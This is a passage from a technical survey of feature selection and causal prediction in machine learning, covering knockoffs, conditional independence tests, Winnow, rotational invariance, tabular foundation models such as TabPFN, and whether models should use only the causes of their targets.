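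The analyst runs the lasso on originals and copies together, starting with a penalty so high that every weight is zero and then lowering it. Each input receives a statistic W. Its size is the penalty at which the first member of the pair gets a nonzero weight, and its sign is positive if that member is the original and negative if it is the copy. A relevant input should enter early and ahead of its copy, which gives a large positive W. An irrelevant input and its copy are interchangeable, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of inputs with W at or below −t therefore gives an estimate of how many irrelevant ones have W at or above t. The procedure finds the smallest t for which

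(1 + number of W at or below −t) / (number of W at or above t) ≤ q

and selects the inputs with W at or above t. If ten inputs are at or above t and one is at or below −t, the ratio is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2, which is acceptable for q = 0.2 but not for q = 0.1.

The added 1 makes the estimate slightly conservative, and Barber and Candès prove that with it the false discovery rate is at most q. It also means that a procedure with q = 0.1 selects either no inputs or at least ten. For knockoffs to select only length and gravity for the pendulum, q would have to be at least 0.5. The method is better suited to genetics, where dozens of inputs may matter.

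Knockoffs also work for X3, the irrelevant input that caused the lasso's error. The copy of X3 has the same correlation of 0.6 with X1 and X2, so it is as likely as X3 to enter the model early. A copy made by shuffling the values of X3 among the examples would lose those correlations, and X3 would then usually enter before its copy despite being irrelevant.

The original method required a linear relation with normally distributed noise, and at least as many examples as inputs. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, removed both requirements and allowed the target to depend on the inputs in any way. But the analyst must know the joint distribution of the inputs, meaning how probable each combination of their values is. The analyst needs this distribution to construct the copies, because swapping any set of inputs with their copies must leave the joint distribution of originals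 and copies unchanged.

Researchers sometimes know this distribution because they set the inputs themselves, for example in gene knockout experiments or computer simulations. In other cases they can estimate it from many records of the inputs without the target, such as genomes from people whose disease status is unknown. The method made twice as many discoveries in British data on Crohn's disease as the original analysis did. The case for the method's accuracy still rests mainly on the proof and on simulations, because a longer list of discoveries is not necessarily more accurate.

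If the analyst only estimates the distribution, the guarantee weakens gradually. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, prove that the false discovery rate can rise in proportion to the error in estimating how each input depends on the others. *Gold after Randomized Sand* (2025) proves for a related method that the loss of control disappears as the estimate becomes accurate. A poor estimate can still push the false discovery rate above its limit. This happened in simulations that Barber and colleagues point to, where the copies matched only the averages and covariances of inputs that often took extreme values.

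### Searching for the Markov blanket

Under mild conditions, the inputs that knockoffs aim to select form the target's Markov blanket. Other methods search for the blanket directly with tests of conditional independence. A simple version starts with an empty list and adds any input that carries information about the target given the inputs already listed. When no more inputs qualify, it removes each input that is independent of the target given the others on the list. This search can miss inputs that matter only in combination. For example, when the target is whether two fair coins match, the search stops with an empty list.

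The tests are also difficult. An analyst can test whether X adds information about Y given Z by comparing examples that share the same value of Z. But if Z consists of ten yes-or-no variables, it has 1,024 possible values, so 1,000 examples average fewer than one per value. If Z is continuous, such as a temperature measured with unlimited precision, no two examples share a value.

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that there is no general way to test whether X and Y are independent given a continuous Z. If a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are conditionally independent, it will also report dependence at most 5% of the time when they are dependent given Z, whatever form the dependence takes. It does no better than ignoring the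 data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time. Roughly, this is because the distant decimal places of Z could encode the value of X. X would then add no information to the exact value of Z, and a finite set of examples cannot rule this out.

The theorem does not apply to ordinary independence, which an analyst can test by shuffling one variable, or to a Z with only a few possible values. It also does not apply if the analyst knows the distribution of X given Z, as knockoffs assume.

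When the distribution is unknown, an analyst can still test conditional independence by assuming that relations among the variables are simple enough to estimate. Shah and Peters propose using any regression method to predict X from Z and Y from Z, then checking whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The false positive rate is approximately right if the product of the mean squared errors in estimating how X and Y each depend on Z shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of examples. This holds if each mean squared error shrinks faster than 1/sqrt(n).

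Their test misses dependence that leaves the errors uncorrelated. For example, suppose two fair coins are each scored +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and Y is +1 if they match and −1 if they do not. Given the second coin, the best prediction is zero for both the first coin and Y. The product of the two errors equals the value of the second coin, which averages zero, so the test does not detect that Y depends on the first coin. An analyst who uses this test to drop variables has to assume that relevant variables leave correlated errors.

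### Lists that change with the analysis

Even a good procedure may select different inputs if the data change slightly. In 2010 Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed *stability selection*, which runs a procedure such as the lasso on many random subsamples of the data and keeps the inputs selected in a large share of the runs. This removes inputs that appear only because of a coincidence in a few examples, but it can also remove relevant ones. If two inputs are nearly identical, the lasso may choose one in half the subsamples and the other in the rest, so neither reaches a threshold of, say, 80%.

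Ramdas (2026), in *The stable false discovery rate*, shows that averaging selections can also increase the share of errors. For example, 20 analyses of the same data might all select one relevant variable, while one of the 20, at random, also selects two irrelevant variables. Each analysis then has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a list that is two-thirds wrong, so its false discovery rate is 1/30, or 3.3%. The selection frequencies are 1 for the relevant variable and 0.05 for each irrelevant one. A researcher who divided follow-up work in those proportions would devote 1/11 of it, or 9.1%, to irrelevant variables. This share is higher because the list with errors has three entries and the others have one, so it counts for more in the average. Ramdas corrects this by dividing each analysis's selections by the length of its list before averaging, which brings the share back to 3.3%.

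He applied the method to the activity of 7,129 gene probes in 38 patients with two types of leukaemia. He ran 120 analyses, varying the treatment of faint measurements, the statistical test and the patients included, and each selected between 178 and 951 probes. Only 66 probes were selected every time, and 4,655 never were. Each probe received a score between 0 and 1 based on how consistently the analyses selected it. In a separate group of 34 patients, the data supported 51% of the probes scoring above 0.75 but only 5.5% of those scoring above 0 and up to 0.25. With so few patients, lack of support does not show that a finding was false. The analyses also tested each probe separately, so a high score indicates that a probe differs between the two diseases but not whether it adds information beyond the other probes.

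If several short lists of variables explain the data equally well, a researcher can report them all. *Cox reduction and confidence sets of models* (Lewis and Battey, 2023) analyses a procedure for this proposed by David Cox and Heather Battey. It illustrates the need for the procedure with a target that depends on only the first two of 25 inputs. The third input is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.99 with both. Given 100 examples, the lasso selected only the second input. Statistical tests could not distinguish this model from three others, which used the first and second inputs, the second and third, or all three. The four models make similar predictions, so this is another case of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues describe.

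Testing every short list is feasible with 25 inputs but not with thousands, so *Cox reduction* first discards most of the inputs. For 1,000 inputs, the analyst arranges them at random in a cube with ten positions along each edge and fits a regression to the ten inputs in every line of the cube. This gives 300 regressions, and each input appears in three of them, with a completely different set of nine inputs each time. An input passes the first round if it is among the two most significant in at least two of its three regressions. The analyst arranges the inputs that pass in a square and repeats the process with a stricter test, then checks all small subsets of what remains. Rearranging the cube should leave roughly the same inputs. A very different result suggests that the procedure is unreliable for those data.

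Lewis and Battey tested the method on real measurements of 4,088 genes in 71 samples, with artificial targets that each depended on three genes. For one target, several irrelevant genes correlated with it more strongly than the relevant genes did. Ranking genes by correlation never retained all three relevant genes, but an improved version of Cox reduction retained them in 95% of runs. The final set of models included the true one in 93% of runs, along with about 555 others on average. For another target, whose three genes were only weakly correlated with one another, ranking by correlation retained all three in 95% of runs and Cox reduction in 4%. For a third target, correlations among the relevant genes masked the effect of one of them, and both methods missed it every time.

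### Selection inside neural networks

A neural network has many weights leading out of each input, so a lasso penalty could set some of them to zero and leave the input in use. A *group penalty* takes the square root of the sum of the squares of each input's outgoing weights, and adds these amounts over the inputs. The weights leading out of an input then become zero together or not at all. Witten used this kind of penalty to find which genes regulate which, though her model was not a neural network. In many networks, shrinking the first layer's weights and enlarging the next layer's to compensate leaves the predictions unchanged, so the penalty has little effect unless the later weights are also limited.

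Another approach multiplies each input by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns during training, and penalizes every gate above 0. Gates and group penalties can both keep inputs that matter only in combination, such as the coins, if training finds the combination. Neither limits the share of selected inputs that are irrelevant. Knockoffs can add such a limit, because their threshold rule also works with importance scores from a neural network if the scoring treats originals and copies alike.

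In *SelectArena*, Schäfer, Matus and colleagues (2026) compare 15 selection methods on 71 real datasets. They use neural networks only as models trained on the selected inputs, so the results do not show how well a network can select inputs internally. To measure how well each method rejects irrelevant inputs, they added random noise inputs, numbering from half to all of the original count. Predictions were best after selection by decision trees, the lasso or a close relative of the lasso. Methods that score each input separately, including the F-test (a standard test of association with the target), were among the best at rejecting noise and at selecting the same inputs when the data were resampled.

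Search methods, which add or remove inputs step by step, were slow and ranked near the bottom for prediction and stability. One of them searched for the Markov blanket. The one-hour time limit may partly explain the poor results, since the benchmark substituted a random selection when a method exceeded it.

The noise in this benchmark favours methods that examine inputs one at a time, because it is unrelated to both the target and the real inputs. An F-test can reject such noise, but it would keep X3 from the lasso example because X3 correlates strongly with the target. Schäfer and colleagues also set the number of selected inputs in advance, so the benchmark does not test whether a method can determine how many are relevant.

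### Effects of the target

All these methods select inputs that carry information about the target, and an effect of the target carries information just as a cause does. In the earlier example, the target has a correlation of 0.71 with its cause, X1, and 0.82 with its effect, X2. If the inputs are scaled to the same variance, the lasso therefore selects X2 before X1. A conditional independence test also keeps X2, because adding it to X1 halves the error. X2 also counts as a correct selection under knockoffs, since it belongs to the target's Markov blanket.

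Some researchers nevertheless call the search for a Markov blanket "causal feature selection". *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) uses the term this way and includes the target's children and the children's other parents among the causal features. Children fail Woodward's test for a cause, because changing a child would not change the target. To drop X2, an analyst needs information that more data from the same setting cannot supply, such as the result of an experiment, the order in which events occurred or data from a setting where the link is different.

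## Which learning methods ignore noise inputs unaided?

Some learning methods give little weight to noise inputs without a separate step to select inputs. They differ in how much more data they need as the number of noise inputs grows. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever at least one of three particular sensors is on. A learner that doesn't know which three matter sees the readings of a million sensors, predicts whether the alarm will sound, and then finds out whether it did.

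There are about 1.7 × 10^17 ways to choose three sensors out of a million. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) describes a method that lists every candidate rule, predicts whatever most of the remaining candidates predict, and deletes those that were wrong. Each mistake removes at least half the list, so the method makes at most log2(1.7 × 10^17), or 57, mistakes. In general, when k of n inputs matter, the limit is at most k·log2(n), so doubling the number of sensors adds only about three mistakes to the limit. However, no computer could store such a list.

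### Multiplying weights instead of adding to them

Littlestone's Winnow algorithm comes close to this limit and stores only one weight per input. In one version, every weight starts at 1, and the algorithm predicts an alarm when the weights of the sensors that are on add up to more than n/2. It changes the weights only after a mistake. If it missed an alarm, it doubles the weight of every sensor that was on. If it predicted an alarm that did not sound, it sets the weight of every sensor that was on to zero. Setting weights to zero never removes a relevant sensor, because all three relevant sensors are off when there is no alarm.

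Each missed alarm doubles at least one relevant weight. A sensor whose weight exceeds n/2 triggers the prediction by itself, so its weight cannot double again. Starting from 1, each relevant weight can therefore double at most log2(n) times, which limits the missed alarms to k·log2(n). To limit the false alarms, consider the total of all the weights. It starts at n, each missed alarm adds at most n/2, and each false alarm removes more than n/2. The total cannot fall below zero, so there can be at most two more false alarms than missed ones. Hence

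mistakes ≤ 2k · log2(n) + 2

The perceptron, an older algorithm, also keeps one weight per input, but it adds a fixed amount to the weights after a missed alarm and subtracts it after a false one. If half a million sensors were on during a missed alarm, the relevant one gains only as much weight as each of the others, so it needs many corrections to outweigh them all. Kivinen and Warmuth (1995) showed in *The Perceptron algorithm vs. Winnow* that an opponent who chooses the examples can force the perceptron to make (n − k + 1)/2 mistakes. With three relevant sensors, the worst cases compare as follows.

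| Number of sensors | Listing every rule | Winnow | Perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at most 27 | at most 61 | at least 499 |
| 1,000,000 | at most 57 | at most 121 | at least 499,999 |

Kivinen and Warmuth also found that the perceptron's mistakes grow almost linearly on simple random data, so its trouble does not depend on an adversary choosing the examples. *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow* (Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer, 1997) raised the lower bound on the perceptron's mistakes to one proportional to k times n.

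Winnow's guarantee limits the number of mistakes on any sequence of examples, but not when they occur. If a relevant sensor is almost never on, Winnow may predict correctly for years and then miss that sensor's first alarm. The version above also assumes that the records are correct. A single unrecorded alarm could permanently set a relevant weight to zero, though a variant that divides the weights instead can recover.

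### Why rotation matters

Least squares has the same difficulty as the perceptron. According to the error formula for the earlier example with 50 noise inputs, least squares requires about 11 training examples per input to keep the error within 10% of the best possible. That is 562 examples for 51 inputs and 11 million for a million inputs.

In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (2004), Andrew Ng explained why some learning methods handle irrelevant inputs better than others. He studied logistic regression, a linear model that predicts probabilities. With a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, as in the lasso, the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. He also proved that any method whose predictions stay the same when the training and test inputs are rotated together needs, in the worst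 case, a number of examples that grows at least linearly with the number of irrelevant inputs.

A rotation replaces the inputs with mixtures of them that preserve all distances between examples. For two inputs, one rotation gives

U = 0.6·X1 − 0.8·X2
V = 0.8·X1 + 0.6·X2

In terms of these mixtures, the rule 5·X1 becomes 3·U + 4·V. The squares of the weights sum to 25 in both versions, so a squared penalty is the same for both. The absolute values sum to 5 in the first and 7 in the second, so an absolute-value penalty favours the version that uses a single input.

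A method is rotationally invariant if rotating the training examples and the new ones in the same way doesn't change its predictions. Least squares, the perceptron and regression with a squared penalty are all rotationally invariant. So are fully connected neural networks trained by plain gradient descent, provided their random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Such a method can't benefit from a target depending on only one input, because it would do equally well if the target depended on a mixture of all of them. Specifying a mixture of a million inputs takes a million numbers, and estimating them takes a comparable number of examples.

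Suppose Y equals X1 exactly, and a learner has 1,000 examples, each with a million independent, normally distributed inputs. Comparing each input with Y across the examples would identify X1. But gradient descent on a linear model that starts with zero weights only adds multiples of the training examples to the weights, so the weights can vary in only 1,000 of the million possible directions. The trained model fits the training examples perfectly, but on average it explains only one thousandth of the variance of Y in new examples.

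### Trees and neural networks on tables

Decision trees are sensitive to rotation of the inputs, because each branch tests one input, such as whether a patient is over 60. A tree branches on a noise input only if that input happens to separate the training examples well. XGBoost, a widely used program, adds up many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) tested whether trees succeed because they ignore uninformative columns. Across 45 datasets, ensembles of trees generally predicted better than neural networks on tables of about 10,000 examples. The researchers then removed columns, starting with those ranked least useful by a tree ensemble. Removing up to half of the columns hardly affected the trees' performance and narrowed the gap between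 them and a simple fully connected network. Adding uninformative columns widened the gap.

They also rotated the inputs, which left the accuracy of one fully connected network almost unchanged but lowered the trees' accuracy so much that the networks now did better. After a rotation, every column mixes relevant and irrelevant inputs, so a tree can no longer avoid the irrelevant ones. The trees lost less accuracy when the researchers discarded the least useful half of the columns before rotating, as one would expect if the noise columns caused much of the loss.

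### Models trained on millions of artificial tables

The networks in those tests had to learn each table from scratch. TabPFN's developers instead trained it once, on millions of synthetic tables. It is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. When a new table has missing answers, TabPFN predicts them from the other rows in a single pass, without changing its weights. Its only input is the values in the table, whereas language models applied to tables may also draw on general knowledge.

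The synthetic tables used to train TabPFN included uninformative columns. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, suggest that the model learned to ignore noise because the tables contained such columns and varied widely. Memorising a coincidence in one table would not have helped it with the next. They tested TabPFN on artificial tables with 1,500 training rows and 4 to 512 columns, only two of which were informative. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. TabPFN's ROC-AUC was 0.974 with six noise columns and remained high as more were added.

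Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, ran a larger test on 42 real datasets. They copied the columns of each table and shuffled the rows of the copies, so that the added columns looked realistic but carried no information about the target. At most they added seven such columns for every original one. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the target's variance that a model explains, and compared each model's score with its own score on the original table. With seven noise columns per original, the median losses were:

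| Model | Median loss of R² |
|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5 | 0.0011 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.0014 |
| TabPFN v3 | 0.0017 |
| TabICL v2 | 0.0026 |
| TabDPT v1.2 | 0.0713 |

TabPFN v2 lost about 0.01 or more on a quarter of the datasets. On artificial tables with only 250 rows, TabICL v2 also lost accuracy noticeably, which fits the general pattern that models need enough data to ignore noise. In a second test, Zhao and colleagues shuffled the values of one noise column among the new rows and measured how much the predictions changed. TabDPT's predictions changed more than 8.5 times as much as TabPFN v2's, though both models responded much more to the original columns than to the noise.

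All this noise was unrelated to the real columns, as in the benchmark by Schäfer and colleagues, and such noise is the easiest kind to reject. Hu and Ghelichi also tried columns computed from the two informative ones. Performance stayed high, but the model's attention shifted partly to the computed columns. Attention is the internal weighting that determines how much each column contributes to later steps. In some cases, one of the informative columns was no longer among the two with the most attention. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, because later steps can cancel a heavily weighted signal.

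### Keeping columns separate

TabDPT compresses each row of a table into a single list of numbers before it compares rows. TabPFN v2 keeps a separate list for every cell and alternates between comparing rows and comparing columns. But the two models also had different training data, so Zhao and colleagues trained small versions of both designs on the same artificial tables, where they could calculate the best possible prediction. When one unknown input matters, that prediction gives input j the weight

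w_j = λ · q_j · c_j

Here c_j is the average product of the input and the target in the table, λ is a constant slightly below 1, and q_j is the probability, given the whole table, that input j is the relevant one. This probability rises exponentially with the square of c_j. In a table with 100 rows, ten inputs and the noise level the researchers used, if c_j is 1 for one input and 0.15 for the other nine, the first input has a q_j of almost exactly 1. If its c_j is only 0.3, its q_j is about one third, and the best prediction still gives some weight to the noise inputs.

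When all the inputs matter, every q equals 1, so the best prediction shrinks every c_j by the same factor, without any estimate of which inputs are relevant. The two designs performed almost equally well in that case. When only one input mattered, the design that compressed rows was much further from the best prediction. The difference between the two designs' squared errors, relative to the size of the best prediction, was 0.34 with 10 inputs and about 0.63 with 20. But separate cells are not essential. TabICL v2 also compresses rows, though only after processing each column, and it withstood the noise columns almost as well as TabPFN.

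### Very wide tables and the comparison with XGBoost

TabPFN v2, which was designed for up to 500 columns, was much less reliable on tables far wider than those in its training. In *TabPFN-Wide*, Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025) tested it on identifying breast cancer subtypes from measurements of 18,206 genes. Its ROC-AUC was 0.733, compared with 0.967 for XGBoost. The researchers then continued TabPFN's training on synthetic tables with up to 5,000 columns, and its score rose to 0.971. The remaining difference from XGBoost is smaller than the uncertainty in either score, but the improvement shows that the original model's weakness came largely from the tables it had trained on.

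Many of those genes may carry some information about the subtype, so Kolberg and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew which inputs were noise. They simulated a trait that depended on a fixed set of genetic variants, then added more and more variants that had no effect on it. XGBoost and the retrained TabPFN lost the least accuracy, while an earlier version of TabICL soon did little better than guessing.

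Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN v2 with XGBoost on 49 classification datasets. They added noise as extra rows, half as many as the table already had, with values drawn at random from each column. Accuracy (the share of correct answers) fell from 0.854 to 0.845 for TabPFN and from 0.828 to 0.821 for XGBoost. Because the noise was added as bad examples, the test doesn't show which of the two copes better with irrelevant inputs.

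The same study did examine one irrelevant detail, the order of the columns. When Biloš and colleagues shuffled the columns, about 1.8% of TabPFN's predictions changed on average. Setting the internal weights that encode a column's position to zero left accuracy at 0.854, so those weights had provided no measurable benefit.

### When no single input helps

Winnow, the lasso and decision trees do best when a relevant input is informative by itself. In the earlier example of the two coins, neither coin is informative alone, so a tree is no more likely to branch on a coin than on a noise input.

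Sparse parity extends this example to more inputs. Each of n inputs is +1 or −1 at random, and the target is the product of k of them. Any smaller group of inputs carries no information about the target, yet very few examples are enough to identify the relevant inputs. If k is three, a wrong set of three inputs fits each example with probability one half. With a million inputs and 70 examples, the chance that at least one wrong set fits them all is about one in 7,000. Finding the right set is difficult because a computer that checked a billion sets a second would need about five years to try them all.

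Barak, Edelman and colleagues showed in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that ordinary neural networks can learn sparse parities by gradient descent without a penalty that favours using few inputs. To see how, suppose there are 101 inputs but only two matter, so that Y = X1·X2. A unit adds up all the inputs with weights of 1 and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first training step changes the weight on input i in proportion to the average of Y·Xi, where examples with a negative total count as zero.

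Y·X1 equals X2, because X1 squared is 1. X2 is slightly more often +1 when the total is positive, so the average of Y·X1 is about 0.04. For an irrelevant input Xi, Y·Xi is a product of three different inputs, and its average is about 0.0004 in size. The weights on the two relevant inputs therefore move 99 times as far as the others, although neither input predicts the target by itself.

In a finite sample, chance adds an error of about 0.7 divided by the square root of the number of examples. The effect of 0.04 exceeds this error only with more than about 320 examples. If four inputs matter instead of two, the average effect of a relevant input falls to about 0.0004, and the number of examples needed rises to about 3 million. For a fixed k, this number grows roughly as n^(k − 1).

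Barak and colleagues found that the number of training steps likewise grows as n raised to a power proportional to k. This is close to the theoretical minimum for methods such as gradient descent that learn from noisy averages over examples. In their experiments, the networks did no better than guessing for most of the training and then improved abruptly, even though the weights on the relevant inputs had been growing throughout.

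## Should a model use only the causes of what it predicts?

In the running example, X1 affects the target, the target affects X2, and h stands for everything else that affects X2:

Y = X1 + e
X2 = Y + h

Statistical selection keeps X2. A causal graph helps an analyst judge what it would cost to keep it or drop it.

### Reading a causal graph

The graph of the example, leaving out e, is

X1 → Y → X2 ← h

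X1 is the target's parent, X2 is the target's child, and h is X2's other parent. An analyst finds out whether two variables carry information about each other by tracing every path between them, following arrows in either direction. Each intermediate variable on a path fits one of three patterns.

| Pattern | Example | Are the two ends related? | And for someone who knows the middle variable? |
|---|---|---|---|
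| Chain | temperature → rod length → period | yes | no |
| Fork | barometer ← air pressure → storm | yes | no |
| Collider | red target → pecking ← tickling | no | yes |

Knowing the middle variable of a chain or a fork blocks the path. A collider blocks the path unless the analyst knows the middle variable or one of its effects. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given what the analyst knows.

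The only path from h to Y runs through X2, which both variables cause. So h is independent of Y, and a model with X1 and h as inputs predicts Y no better than a model with X1 alone. But if the model also has X2, adding h lets it predict Y exactly, because Y = X2 − h.

For example, let Y be a person's weight, X1 their height, h the weight of their clothes, and X2 the reading on a bathroom scale when they weigh themselves dressed. If people choose their clothes without regard to their weight, h alone doesn't help predict Y, but subtracting h from X2 gives Y.

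| Inputs | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| h | 2 |
| X1 | 1 |
| X1 and h | 1 |
| X2 | 0.67 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 |
| X2 and h | 0 |

As with the two coins, whether an input is relevant depends on which other inputs the model has. An analyst who already has X2 and h can predict the target perfectly, and so would discard X1, the only recorded cause of the target. If the scales also made random errors, X1 would become useful again and the Markov blanket would contain all three variables.

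### The case for the causal parents

As long as nothing changes, no set of inputs predicts better than the Markov blanket. Tople, Sharma and Nori (2020) explain in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* why the blanket can fail after an intervention. If someone sets the value of a child of the target, the child no longer carries information about the target, but a model trained earlier still gives it weight. Suppose someone sets X2 at random, with the same variance as before. The model that gives X1 and X2 weights of 0.5 now has an error of 2, while the error from X1 alone is still 1.

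Tople and colleagues accept that a model may need to use effects of the target, such as symptoms when it predicts a disease. Such a model assumes that nobody will intervene on the symptoms, which is false if a patient takes a drug that lowers fever. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes both approaches in medical research. Lemmon and colleagues selected inputs from the Markov blanket or from the outcome's parents and children, whereas Piccininni argued for using only the parents.

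The argument for using only a target's direct causes is that its relation to them describes the mechanism that produces it, and changes elsewhere don't affect that mechanism. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) turned this argument into a theorem. A set of inputs is invariant if the distribution of the target given those inputs is the same in every environment. Across all environments that keep this distribution unchanged, however else they differ, the predictor with the smallest error in its worst environment is the best predictor that uses only the invariant set.

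The running example shows why. A model that uses only X1 has an error of 1 in every such environment, because e does not change. Any model that gives X2 some weight has an error of more than 1 in the environment where somebody sets X2 at random, because X2 is useless there. Its worst case is therefore worse than that of X1 alone, however well it does elsewhere.

This guarantee holds for the causal parents only if the data include all of them and the target's own mechanism stays the same. Because the guarantee concerns the worst case, it is useful only if the other inputs could change a lot. An analyst with data from several environments can test whether a set of inputs has been invariant so far, but not whether it will remain so in the next environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no useful guarantee is possible without an assumption of this kind.

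They also compared average errors. Let X2 = γY + h, where γ differs between environments. If γ averages zero, a regression on all inputs, fitted to the combined data, does worse on average in new environments than the invariant set. If γ averages some other value, the invariant set wins once γ varies enough. For the model fitted where γ = 1, the average error over environments in which γ averages 1 is

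0.5 + 0.5 · (variance of γ)

which is worse than the error from X1 alone once the variance exceeds 1.

The theorem concerns invariant sets, and the parents are not always the only such set. The scale reading and the clothes also form one, as long as nobody tampers with the scales. Predictions from them hold even if the target's own mechanism changes, as when a new diet alters how weight depends on height, which would ruin a prediction from height. Measuring instruments in general work this way. A thermometer's reading is an effect of the temperature, and people trust it because its makers have kept that link stable. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) proposes choosing between invariant sets by comparing their worst cases, which requires judging which mechanisms are likely to change.

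Using only the parents may also protect privacy. Tople and colleagues simulated attackers who tried to work out whether a record was in a model's training data. The attackers who targeted networks that used all inputs were right up to 80% of the time when the test data differed from the training data, but those who targeted models that used only the parents did little better than guessing.

### Braking because the brake light is on

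A model that chooses actions can break a correlation it relies on. In imitation learning, a training program learns a *policy*, a rule that maps observations to actions, from records of what an expert did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the danger with two driving policies. One takes the view of the road and the dashboard as input, and the other takes only the view of the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes.

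An expert who brakes for a pedestrian usually keeps braking for a while, so a lit brake light on the dashboard at one moment predicts braking at the next. The policy with the dashboard in its input can match most of the expert's recorded actions by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only when the policy itself brakes, so a policy that relies on the light never starts braking.

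In graph terms, this is a fork. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as the common cause of the expert's braking and the light. If the expert responds only to the hazard, a policy that detected it perfectly would not need the light. But a pedestrian is harder to recognise than a small lamp that is always in the same place.

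Besides giving the example of the two cars, de Haan and colleagues trained policies to drive a weak car up a hill, control a simulated one-legged robot and play three Atari games. Some of the policies could see the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a number on the screen. All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on records set aside for testing. But when they had to act for themselves, the policies that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or never did as well. In Pong, they predicted the expert's recorded actions more accurately than the others but played worse.

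The same pattern appears in results that de Haan and colleagues quote from Wang and others, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The extra input here was the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on the expert's records (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
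| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied widely, but every measure of driving was worse for the policy that predicted better.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained one network on random subsets of its inputs, with each subset identified in the input. With n inputs, the network contains 2^n policies, one for each subset. The researchers then either ran some of these policies and used a regression on the rewards to estimate which inputs helped, or asked the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagreed most. Both approaches gathered evidence that the original records did not contain. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a method that needs no new interaction, but only because it assumes from the start that the previous action is the input to distrust.

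### Sixteen tests on real data

These examples include a link that was certain to break. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt asked whether causal inputs help when the environments come from real data. They used 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about people, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had one environment for training and a different one for testing.

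Nobody knows the causal graphs for such data, so Nastl and Hardt classified the inputs by consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They called an input *causal* if it almost certainly affects the target and the target is unlikely to affect it. A wider group, called *arguably causal*, also included inputs that plausibly affect the target and inputs with effects in both directions. They called an input *anti-causal* if the target almost certainly affects it.

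In one task, models predicted whether a person had been diagnosed with diabetes, and the environments were groups of people of different races. Four of the 25 inputs counted as causal: education, sex, marital status and past smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

In all 16 tasks, models with every input had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environment, allowing for statistical error. Models with only the arguably causal inputs came next, and models with only the strictly causal inputs came last. Using only causal inputs also did not reduce the *shift gap*, the change in accuracy between the two environments, except in one task, hospital mortality. There, the model gave every patient the more common answer. Changes in the inputs don't affect such a model, so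 a small gap alone doesn't show that a model predicts well.

Even anti-causal inputs, which are effects of the target, improved accuracy in the new environment when added to the causal inputs in all five tasks that had them. Algorithms for inferring the target's direct causes from data did not help the causal approach. They returned any causes in only 6 of 34 attempts, and one algorithm classified weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though Nastl and Hardt regard it as an effect.

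In the only exception, dropping a cause improved accuracy in the new environment. The task was to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly, and the dropped cause was the skill the question tested, which clearly affects the answer.

The result is partly due to how little information the strict lists of causal inputs contained. Two hospital tasks had 7,491 inputs, of which five counted as causal, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models mostly gave the more common answer. The comparison with arguably causal inputs is fairer. Models using those inputs had shift gaps indistinguishable from those of the full models in 15 tasks, so dropping the remaining inputs brought no gain in stability to offset any loss of accuracy.

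Nastl and Hardt doubt that the theorem's assumptions hold in data like these, though they do not dispute the theorem itself. They point out that social scientists rarely expect a causal effect to be the same everywhere. Smaller classes, for example, improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. They also suggest why using all the inputs might work. If a new environment changes only how common each combination of inputs is, and not what each combination implies about the target, the best predictor in the old environment is also the best in the new one.

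### Mild shifts, doubtful labels and missing causes

The theorem concerns the worst environment, but the actual new environment may be much milder. In the running example, the model fitted where γ = 1 predicts better than X1 alone for every γ between 0.38 and 2.62, so the link between the target and its effect can lose more than half its strength before dropping the effect improves predictions. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal inputs became the best choice only after a strong shift.

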